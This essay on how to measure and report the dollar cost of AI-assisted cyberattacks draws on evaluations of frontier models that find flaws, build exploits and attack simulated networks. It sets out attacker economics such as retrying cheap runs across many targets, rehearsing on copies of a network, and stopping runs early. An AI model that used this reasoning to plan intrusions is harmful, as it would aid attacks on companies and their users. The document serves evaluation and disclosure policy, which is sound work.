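Getting into the internal network is the closest of these to a successful attack. Thirteen of 20 people managed it with AI and three without. The gain is uncertain because so few people succeeded without AI. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates, ignoring the pairing, runs from 1.5 to 13, and even the low end is a real improvement.

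The table leaves out the model's fees, but AI would still lower the cost of each break-in unless the fees for one session came to more than about 3.3 times the tester's pay.

The AI group also took 505 actions against targets outside the permitted area, compared with eight in the other group. For a professional, this could be a costly breach of contract. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, though careless activity might alert defenders.

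Yu and colleagues also ran the same model once on its own. It made 22 findings, more than the average person in either group, but didn't get into the internal network. They take this failure as a sign that deeper attacks remain difficult without a human. One failure is very little evidence, since it is compatible with any success rate up to 95%.

### One successful run against an expert's hours

Trials are slow and expensive, so many reports instead compare a model's successful run with the time an expert would need. AISI's estimate of 20 expert hours for its 32-step network attack lends itself to this. Suppose a model succeeds in three runs out of ten, each run costs $400, and an expert charges $100 an hour:

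| What the comparison includes | Model | Expert | Model's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One successful run and the estimated 20 hours | $400 | $2,000 | 5-fold |
| The model's failures as well | $1,333 | $2,000 | 1.5-fold |
| The failures of both | $1,333 | $6,000 | 4.5-fold |

The last row assumes that the expert succeeds half the time and gives up after 40 hours otherwise, so each success takes 60 hours on average. Leaving out the failures of either the model or the expert makes that one look more efficient than it is. The two errors nearly cancel in this example, but there is no reason to expect that in general. Even a measured expert time is a hindsight figure if it averages only the experts who solved the task.

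Often the expert's time is estimated rather than measured. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks in one of its cyber test suites and used expert estimates for the rest. Those estimates could be too high or too low. If the 20 hours in the example should have been 10, the model in the second row would cost more than the expert.

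Speed comparisons have the same weakness. In 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in several hacking contests and reported that when the model could solve a challenge, it was as fast as elite human teams or faster. In one contest it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. In two harder contests, it solved none. Its speed on the challenges it solved was real, but it gave no indication of how long the other challenges would take. (Current models are far more capable.)

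Evaluators can avoid guessing at expert hours by giving people and models the same task. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, which tested ten professionals and seven AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Such a comparison can show whether an agent could replace a professional, but not how much AI helps a novice. Many attackers can't hire a skilled accomplice at any price, so their relevant alternative is to attempt the attack without AI and probably fail.

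## What the cost says about who could attack

Many people could afford an attack with an expected cost per success of $500. Whether money is the main thing stopping them depends on what happens after a failed run.

### When attackers can keep trying

Cost matters most to attackers who have many possible targets and don't care which ones they hit. Irregular adds the conditions that a failed attempt leaves the target unchanged and that the attacker faces little risk of punishment. Suppose an attacker makes one run against each of 1,000 companies, and each run costs $10 and succeeds 2% of the time. The attacker spends $10,000 and breaks into about 20 companies, at $500 each. If a break-in brings in more than $500 after other expenses, the attack is profitable, and the low success rate doesn't protect the companies as a group. GPT-5's search for flawed smart contracts was a marginal example,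 since its revenue only slightly exceeded its cost.

A lower cost also makes more targets worth attacking. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many companies rely on "attacker scarcity", meaning that skilled attackers are few and prefer valuable targets, so a software company with 50 employees may be fairly safe without being well defended. An attacker who would gain $5,000 by breaking into that company won't spend $20,000 to do it, but might spend $1,500.

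### When only a few attempts are possible

A spy agency that wants to enter one particular guarded network may not be able to keep retrying, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, cause a political scandal or permanently close the route. If the agency can make only three attempts before that happens, and p is 0.02, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. At $10 per run, the three attempts cost $30, and a budget of $1 million would not improve its odds. An attacker who can retry without these consequences could spend $500 on fifty runs and have a 64% chance.

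A limit on attempts can also change which model is more dangerous:

| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run | $10 | $1,000 |
| Success rate | 2% | 50% |
| Expected cost per success | $500 | $2,000 |
| Chance of success in three attempts | 6% | 87.5% |

The cheap model is the better buy for someone attacking thousands of small companies, but it is nearly useless against the guarded network. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of success within three attempts needs a model that succeeds in about 54% of its runs.

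The 6% figure holds only if money can't raise p. Sometimes it can, because an attacker who knows what software the target uses may be able to build a private copy of the network and rehearse on it. The model can fail hundreds of times on the copy without alerting anyone, and the attacker then uses only the attack that worked. The expected cost per success applies to the rehearsal, and the limit of three attempts applies to the finished attack, which may be far more reliable than a fresh run. How much rehearsal helps depends on how closely the copy matches the real network, including its alarms.

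### From cost to expected harm

A cost per success doesn't show how many people would attack or how much damage they would do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that capability tests alone can't measure risk for this reason, and they ask evaluators to include economic measures. A common kind of risk model multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

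Cost directly affects the second factor. An attacker who has a yearly budget B and pays c per run can make B/c attempts. If a share p of them succeed, the attacker has B × p/c successes a year, which is the budget divided by the expected cost per success. Fifty attackers with $10,000 each and an expected cost of $1,000 per success would succeed 500 times a year in total. At $100,000 of harm per success, that comes to $50 million a year. Mistakenly using a hindsight cost of $10 would give $5 billion.

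Cost can affect the number of attackers too, since more people can afford a cheaper attack. For guarded targets, the number of attempts depends on how soon the defenders react, and cost may hardly affect it.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of this type for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a paper from SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. For each kind, they used case studies and data on past attacks to estimate the four factors without AI, then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve security tasks of a given difficulty. In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models, so a lower cost per attempt is only one of the ways AI adds to the danger.

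Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one of the risk models, and language models simulating experts helped produce the rest. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. Good data on expected cost could help estimate these quantities, because cost limits how many attempts an attacker can afford. But the risk models take benchmark scores as input rather than costs, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

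One objection is that such a product may be less informative than simply asking experts how much damage they expect. Errors in the factors multiply. If the errors in the four factors are independent, the product is about as likely to be off by a factor of nine as each factor is to be off by a factor of three. If all four are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81. The factors also influence each other. A profitable attack attracts more attackers, and heavy losses make defenders spend more on security. SaferAI models the factors as independent and the defences as fixed, while an expert making an overall forecast can take both effects into account.

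Experts find narrow questions easier to answer than an overall forecast, and breaking the forecast into such questions shows where they disagree. Two experts who give the same overall forecast may have imagined different attacks. Neither method has much of a track record for AI-enabled attacks, so it seems sensible to use both and look into any large gap between their results.

### Worms and the price of an exploit

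Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, did use both. Their study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, concerns worms that destroy or lock up data as they spread between machines. The hardest part of building such a worm is developing what they call an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software without the user doing anything. They asked what would happen if AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop one with three months of full-time work.

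The study's risk model combined attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. In this model, expected damage from the first major worm attack would be about $1 billion to $10 billion more per year than without the AI. Experts and skilled forecasters also estimated the overall risk directly, and their answers implied a three- to fivefold increase. The two methods gave results of a similar size, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the same small group, 17 to 21 people in each round, answered both kinds of question after reading an early version of the study.

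In the 25% scenario, the expected cost of each exploit is $120,000 in labour, plus model fees, if a hacker's time is worth $10,000 a month and those who fail also work for three months. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an exploit of this kind. Under these assumptions, AI would make elite exploits much cheaper. However, the brokers' price is a poor guide to what a criminal would otherwise pay, because brokers sell to governments and a lone hacker may be unable to buy an exploit at any price.

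These worms also show that reusing an exploit can take much less time and money than finding one. Analysts at the US National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind an exploit called EternalBlue and writing the code. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit on 14 April 2017. The WannaCry worm used it 28 days later, and the NotPetya worm used it in June. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The attackers got the exploit for nothing. Destructive software comparable to theirs now sells for around $1,000, and the other programs they used were free.

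The hindsight cost and the expected cost per success both measure the cost of finding or building an attack for the first time, so neither shows the cost of reusing it. If an exploit costs $20,000 to find and $5 to use on each further target, an attacker who hits 1,000 targets pays $25 per target, while someone who copies the exploit pays $5 per target. Reuse is limited because each attack makes defenders more likely to notice the exploit and repair the flaw.

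A free exploit didn't enable everyone to build a worm either. North Korea built WannaCry and Russia built NotPetya, and no lone hacker released anything as damaging in the months after EternalBlue leaked. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry could have taken 3 to 25 person-months to build even with the exploit available.

Making one step of an attack cheaper may change little if another step is the main obstacle. Language models made it cheap to write convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another group's count of phishing attacks fell sharply that year when a service offering free web addresses shut down. The supply of cheap web addresses may have mattered more than the cost of writing emails, though criminals may also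 have been slow to adopt the new tools.

### What the hindsight cost is good for

The hindsight cost is a bad guide to what an attacker would pay today, but it is useful as a second figure because it hints at what the attacker might pay later. As p approaches 1, there are fewer failed runs to pay for, until only the hindsight cost is left. In Irregular's cryptography challenge, where a success cost $2.87 and a failure $3.83, a better model with the same costs per run would change the expected cost as follows:

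| Success rate | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (as measured) | $224 |
| 10% | $37 |
| 50% | $6.70 |
| 90% | $3.30 |
| 100% | $2.87 |

Most of the saving comes from the first improvements in success rate. A model that still fails nine times out of ten costs $187 less per success than the one Irregular tested.

Such improvements can happen quickly. If Claude Mythos Preview's runs in Anthropic's Firefox test cost as much as those of Claude Opus 4.6, the expected cost of an exploit fell from about $2,000 to about $16 between the two models. In early 2026, the $11 price of a single run would have been a better guess at the next model's expected cost than the $2,000 figure. But the drop would have been much smaller without the two easiest flaws.

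The expected cost may never fall to the hindsight cost, for several reasons. When successes are rare, the successful runs may be the ones that happened to find a short route. A better model will also succeed by longer routes, which raises the average cost of a successful run. A harder task may need longer runs from the start, so the hindsight cost of an easy task doesn't apply to it.

However good the model is, most runs in a search for unknown flaws may still fail because there is nothing to find. Suppose only one of a thousand OpenBSD files contains a serious flaw, and a perfect model searches them in random order at $20 each. It will find the flaw after about 500 runs on average, at a cost of about $10,000. Only a better guess about where to look could bring that cost close to the $50 spent on the winning run.

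### Why a dollar figure ages

Any published cost goes out of date, because AI companies change their prices, newer models succeed more often or use fewer tokens, and developers fix the software that the evaluators tested. The first two changes usually make attacks cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and estimates that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

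At that rate, a $20,000 search like Anthropic's would cost about $1,540 after one year, $118 after two and $9 after three. The three-year figure is particularly doubtful because the decline in cost slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Other researchers measure AI prices differently and find that they fall much more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before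 answering, increased token use faster than token prices fell.

| Measure | Fall per year | A $20,000 search after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | $1,540 | $118 |
| Price of a given score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold | $2,000–$4,000 | $200–$800 |
| Quality-adjusted posted prices (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | $9,600 | $4,600 |
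| Price per completed task (Zhu) | None | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The first row is in principle the closest match for an attacker who can switch to whichever model is cheapest, but benchmark prices may not carry over to attacks. The benchmarks in that row mostly test self-contained problems, while an attack on a network can take tens of millions of tokens and depends on a long series of actions. Benchmark scores are also averages over many questions, so a cheaper model with the same score may still be worse at the one rare thing an attacker needs. Models may also have seen some benchmark questions in training. When Zhu excluded benchmarks that showed signs of this, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, which is large compared with 0.73.

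Other costs, such as human review, may not fall at the same rate as the cost of running the model. Attackers may also be unable to use the cheapest capable model, because its developer restricts access or the model refuses to help.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact rate, but not to assume that costs will stay where they are. If runs of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview cost about the same, exploit-building on the full Firefox test improved far faster between the two models than the 13-fold rate. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release should expect a $20,000 figure to be too high within a year.

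### Defenders can search too

Developers can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, and they have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code and can retry as often as they like without being detected. One repair also protects every user who installs it, so a developer who spends $20,000 on a search may protect thousands of users from attack.

The developer is at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and the developer's search has a 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all 20 is only 36%. If an attacker independently has a 50% chance of finding each flaw, the attacker has a 40% chance of finding at least one that the developer missed.

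The developer's and the attacker's searches may not be independent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited the same two smart contracts out of 2,849. If models tend to find the same flaws, a developer who searches first will fix most of those an attacker with a similar model would find, which is an argument for giving defenders early access. Halstead and Righetti's typical respondent thought a four-month head start for defenders before a model's public release would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be long enough.

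Their doubts are reasonable, because finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users install the patch. Microsoft patched the flaws behind EternalBlue on 14 March 2017, 59 days before WannaCry, but many people hadn't installed the patch by then. A published patch can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes. Since Mythos Preview could build working attacks from known Linux flaws, machines that are slow to update may now be at greater risk.

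The amount of repair work has grown quickly. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- or critical-severity flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Each flaw needs a repair, and everyone who uses the software has to decide how urgently to install it. Irregular expects attackers to add to this work by setting off more alarms. AI can help with much of the work, but a company has to check every alarm, while an attacker can ignore any target that looks difficult.

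So far, the evidence on actual attacks is mixed. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 80 reported attacks in 2025 in which the attackers used AI or probably did, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 ones. These are counts of published reports, so some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a poll of individuals could easily miss a rise in attacks on companies.

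## What current reports disclose and what they should

To calculate an expected cost from the cost of a successful run, readers need to know how many other runs there were and what they cost. Developers usually publish test results in the system card that accompanies a new model. When Irregular proposed expected cost per success as a standard measure, it found that system cards typically gave success rates but little or nothing about cost, though it named two exceptions.

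Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the success rate, the average cost of a run and the average cost of a successful run on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Readers can divide the average cost of a run by the success rate to get the expected cost of a success, then compare it with the hindsight cost, which is the average cost of a successful run. But CyberGym covers many tasks, so the result is a pooled figure and is a poor guide to the cost of any one hard task.

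The other exception was OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 and included results from Irregular's challenges. With a limit of 1,000 turns per run, the average cost per success was $3.70 for simulated network attacks, $10.80 for finding and exploiting flaws, and $12.90 for evading security monitoring. Average cost per success is the right kind of figure to report, but these averages covered only the challenges that the model solved.

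Leaving unsolved challenges out of an average cost can make a better model look more expensive. Suppose an old model solves nine challenges at $10 per success and never solves a tenth, so its average is $10. A new model solves the same nine at $5 each and the tenth at $500. Its average is $54.50, although it does better than the old model on every challenge. A report can avoid this by giving the cost for each challenge, or by comparing the models only on challenges that both solved and listing the rest separately.

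OpenAI gave no costs for its own cyber tests of GPT-5.2. In one test, the model attacked nine simulated networks 16 times each and passed a network if any run succeeded. A model that succeeds once in 16 runs gets the same pass as one that succeeds every time, although the first result suggests an average of 16 runs per success and the second an average of one. GPT-5.2 passed on six networks and an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, passed on seven. That difference could easily be luck. If two models each have a 5% chance of success per run on a network, one will pass and the other fail about half the time.

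OpenAI published 95% intervals for some success rates, using a method called the *bootstrap*. It repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded attempts at each problem and measures how much the success rate varies between samples. OpenAI warns that these intervals can be too narrow when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. For example, if a model fails all 16 attempts at a problem, every sample also contains only failures, so the bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though the true success rate could be as high as 17%.

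### Ratios, tokens and hours

Irregular's later reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol compare each model's cost per success with its predecessor's but give no dollar figures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) quotes Irregular's estimate that each successful solution with the next model, GPT-6 Astra, cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming both models had the same price per token.

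Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* words the finding differently, describing "successful runs" as substantially less expensive, which could mean the hindsight cost. The distinction matters because GPT-6 Astra also succeeded more often. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. If the cost of every run, successful or not, fell to a third, the expected cost per success would fall to about 15% of its earlier level. If the expected cost itself fell to a third, the cost of an average run fell by only about 27%. Both calculations treat the suite as one task with a single success rate. Irregular could have made clear which cost it meant by reporting a dollar total and the number of successes.

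Readers can't fill the gap by combining reports, either. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of the 197 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite. By September, the suite had 226 challenges and the model had solved 34. Its success rate on the hard challenges was 5% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and 17% in Irregular's September comparison. Irregular's comparison of the two models is fair because it used the same version of the suite for both, but a cost from July and one from September may describe different sets of challenges.

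OpenAI has improved how it reports the computation behind its results. For GPT-5.6, it plotted results at different levels of reasoning effort, meaning how long the model thinks, instead of giving a single score. For GPT-6 Astra, it reported both pass@1 and pass@4 on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, and counted the tokens from all four attempts. At pass@4, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%, with GPT-6 Astra using about a quarter as many output tokens. Because the token counts include failed attempts, they allow a fair comparison of how much output each model needed to reach its result.

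The most alarming results in the same card have no such count. OpenAI's experts had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without human guidance on its research. The model took 29 hours to build a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. The operating system attack took up to 12 hours. OpenAI does not report the spending or the number of attempts. The model could use up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task), so the 41 hours spent on the browser might represent from 41 to more than 2,600 hours of model work.

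Reports of failures should include costs too. Irregular points out that a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2, and it asks evaluators to report what they spent on running the model and on helping it. By the rule of three, no success after $10,000 suggests an expected cost above about $3,300, while no success after $2 suggests only that it is above 67 cents. In July 2026, OpenAI cited GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to build a complete attack on hardened software as evidence that the model was below the company's highest risk level. It said the runs lasted several days and used a large amount of computing, but gave no total, so readers couldn't tell how expensive an attack would have to be for the test to miss it.

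| Test | Attempts reported | Cost or effort reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on Irregular's challenges | "Multiple" | $3.70 to $12.90 per success, solved challenges only |
| GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's simulated networks | 16 per network | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox | 250 in total | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's suites | Not given | Cost per success relative to GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench | 4 per challenge | Output tokens for all attempts |
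| GPT-6 Astra on a browser and an operating system | Not given | Hours |
| GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's suites | Not given | Cost per success relative to GPT-5.6 Sol |

Shared benchmarks could make companies' results easier to compare. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses. But OpenAI ran ExploitGym with limits of two and six hours in July, and with a token limit and no time limit in September. A score on such a test means little unless the report also gives the limit.

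News reports can give a hindsight cost even when a model never fails. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model solved AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That is a hindsight cost because the fastest run was picked afterwards, and the average run probably cost more. Twelve successes in a row suggest a success rate of at least 78%, so failures would add fairly little to the expected cost.

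### Score, spending or the whole curve

A single figure for cost per success depends on the run limit, so some researchers prefer to report how results change with spending. METR surveyed the reporting options in July 2026, without recommending one for every purpose. The survey starts from a curve that gives a model's score for each amount of money, tokens or time. The score can be the probability of completing one task or the share of tasks completed.

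Most evaluations report the *score at fixed spending*, which is one point on that curve. This works well if the curve has levelled off at that budget. If it is still rising, a different budget might change the scores a lot, or even reorder the models.

Studies of falling AI prices use *spending at fixed score*, the least a model must spend to reach a chosen score. This measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches the score. METR sees some reason to think that new models can achieve results that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price, and a measure of efficiency alone would not show that.

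Reports can avoid choosing a single point by publishing the whole curve of success probability against the amount of computing used. METR's example is the curve OpenAI published for Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which its model disproved in May 2026. The conjecture concerned how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The curve is much more informative than the cost of the first successful run, because it shows how reliably the model could solve the problem again. The same measurement would have revealed p for the OpenBSD file. The choice of problem still depends on hindsight, since OpenAI had reason to measure this one only after the model had solved it. The curve doesn't show how many other famous problems the model would fail to solve at the same cost.

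A curve can also contain the expected cost per success at every run limit. Let P(u) be the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have spent u. A run is still spending at that point with probability 1 − P(u), if no run gives up early. The average cost of a run with limit t is therefore the area above the curve between 0 and t:

expected cost per success at limit t = ∫₀ᵗ (1 − P(u)) du ÷ P(t)

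In the earlier example with 100 runs, one succeeded at $5 and nine more at $10. The area up to $10 is $5 × 1 + $5 × 0.99, or $9.95. Dividing by the 10% success rate gives $99.50, the same answer as before.

The formula works only if the curve tracks the same runs as spending on them increases. METR distinguishes this from making separate runs with different budgets, because a model told it has a week may work differently from one told it has a day. For separate runs, readers need the average spending per run at each budget, which they can divide by the success rate at that budget to get the expected cost.

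METR also describes measures that compare models with humans. One, the *expenditure horizon*, is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a human given the same money. For someone choosing between a model and a hired expert, this is more useful than either one's score alone. Calculating it also requires a curve of human performance against spending, which is expensive to obtain.

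### Security agents at the same cost

Kassianik and colleagues used several of these measures in July 2026. In the offensive tests, models attempted each of Cybench's 39 capture-the-flag challenges three times. Most models had a spending limit of $2.10 per run. Like AISI, the researchers could use the same runs to calculate results for lower limits.

The paper's column for dollars per solve seems to be three times too high for the purposes of expected cost. It divides the bill for all three rounds by the number of challenges solved in an average round. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro give this away. With a limit of $0.75 per run, one round of 38 challenges could have cost at most $28.50, but the paper gives a bill of $64.58. Since Kassianik and colleagues published the totals as well, the cost per successful run is easy to recalculate:

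| Model and run limit | Success rate | Cost of all 117 runs | Cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.10 | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.14 |

With the same $2.10 limit, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.8 by about ten percentage points. When both scored about 76%, DeepSeek cost about a third as much. Raising DeepSeek's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 produced about 12 more successes for an extra $18.45. That is roughly $1.50 per additional success, more than four times the average under the lower limit.

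The last row shows why ranking models by cost per success alone can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol looks cheapest because it refused about 91% of the time, and refusals cost almost nothing. Claude Fable 5 refused every time. Reports need to state whether safeguards were on, because results like these reflect the companies' safeguards and don't show what the models could do for someone who got past them.

In the defensive tests, models investigated two simulated break-ins by searching security logs and answering 31 questions. More money helped much less here. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's limit to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, and used its tools 603 times, while DeepSeek used its tools more than 4,400 times. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attackers gain from extra computing, while defenders depend more on choosing the right searches.

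That contrast is plausible, but one pair of benchmarks is weak evidence for it. The defensive questions have been public since 2017, and some models could answer many of them without tools, presumably from memory. A model that remembers an answer gains nothing from a bigger budget, and one that already scores 94% has little room to improve. The reported costs also exclude human analysts' time, which could easily cost more than the roughly $30 spent on the model.

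### A minimum disclosure

Irregular recommends that reports give token counts as well as dollar costs, so that readers can update the cost when prices change. AISI suggests calculating cost per success at several budgets, because a high budget limit can inflate the figure, and METR notes that spending should ideally include every cost, not only the model's. The list below adds to these recommendations the items that are needed, judging by the earlier examples, and fills them in for Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

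| Item | OpenBSD search |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | A serious flaw, with the level of seriousness set afterwards |
| How the evaluators chose targets | The model ranked the files; the rank of the winning file is unpublished |
| Number of runs, including failures | About 1,000 |
| Run limit | Unpublished |
| Total spending in dollars | Under $20,000 |
| Total spending in tokens | Unpublished |
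| Number of successes | 1 serious flaw; "several dozen" other findings, exact count unpublished |
| 95% interval for expected cost per success | Roughly $3,600 to $790,000, calculated from the figures above |
| Review effort | Unpublished for this search |
| Cost of the winning run, labelled as hindsight | Under $50 |

Carlini and colleagues did better than most by publishing the number of runs and the total cost, and by warning readers about the $50 figure. The items they left out would still change what readers can conclude. For example, at the model's list prices, $20,000 buys either 160 million output tokens or 800 million input tokens, so the total cost is only a rough guide to how much work the model did.

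For a test with many tasks, the report should give the number of runs, the number of successes and the spending for each task, or at least for each level of difficulty. It should also explain why the search stopped. None of this requires new measurements. Kassianik and colleagues used Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software, which records cost and token use automatically. Review time is harder to report because people have to log it, but even a rough estimate in hours would help.

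The interval accounts only for chance. Irregular suggests adding a buffer for attackers who have better tools or techniques than the evaluators, but doesn't specify a size. The buffer can't be a fixed percentage, since a new scaffold might halve the cost of one task and make another possible for the first time. As a practical substitute, reports can state how many scaffolds and prompts the evaluators tried and what that effort cost.

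### Would full figures help attackers?

A developer might worry, with some reason, that publishing these figures would help criminals budget for attacks. If people believe that a 1% success rate makes an attack impractical, both attackers and defenders will learn otherwise from a report that a success costs $100. Detailed curves could also save an attacker money. In the invented example with 100 runs, someone who knew to stop each run at $10 instead of $50 would pay about $100 per success instead of $278.

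Reports that omit the total cost of a search often publish a figure that is more tempting to attackers, the cost of the successful run alone. A criminal who reads that finding a serious flaw costs $50 has more reason to try than one who reads that the search cost $20,000. Attackers with access to a model can also measure its costs themselves with a few hundred dollars' worth of runs, while most defenders and policymakers never will. Nor does the total reveal how an attack works. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-6 Astra's attacks and the names of the products it broke into, and it could have published the total cost without revealing either.

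Developers should normally publish the totals. If a flaw has not been fixed, or a curve would show attackers how to search much more cheaply, a developer can give the details to government institutes and outside evaluators first and publish them later.

Reports should give a range such as $3,600 to $790,000, even if it confuses some people or looks like an admission of ignorance, because the expected cost really is that uncertain. If a report gives only $20,000, readers may treat one lucky or unlucky search as a price, and see a trend when the next model's search costs $10,000. Irregular accepts that success rates are easier for the general public to understand, but plain counts can make the range easier to follow: "About 1,000 runs, costing under $20,000 in total, found one flaw this serious. With only one success, the average cost of finding another could be several times lower than $20,000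 or many times higher. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it out beforehand." The interval can go in a table for readers who need it.
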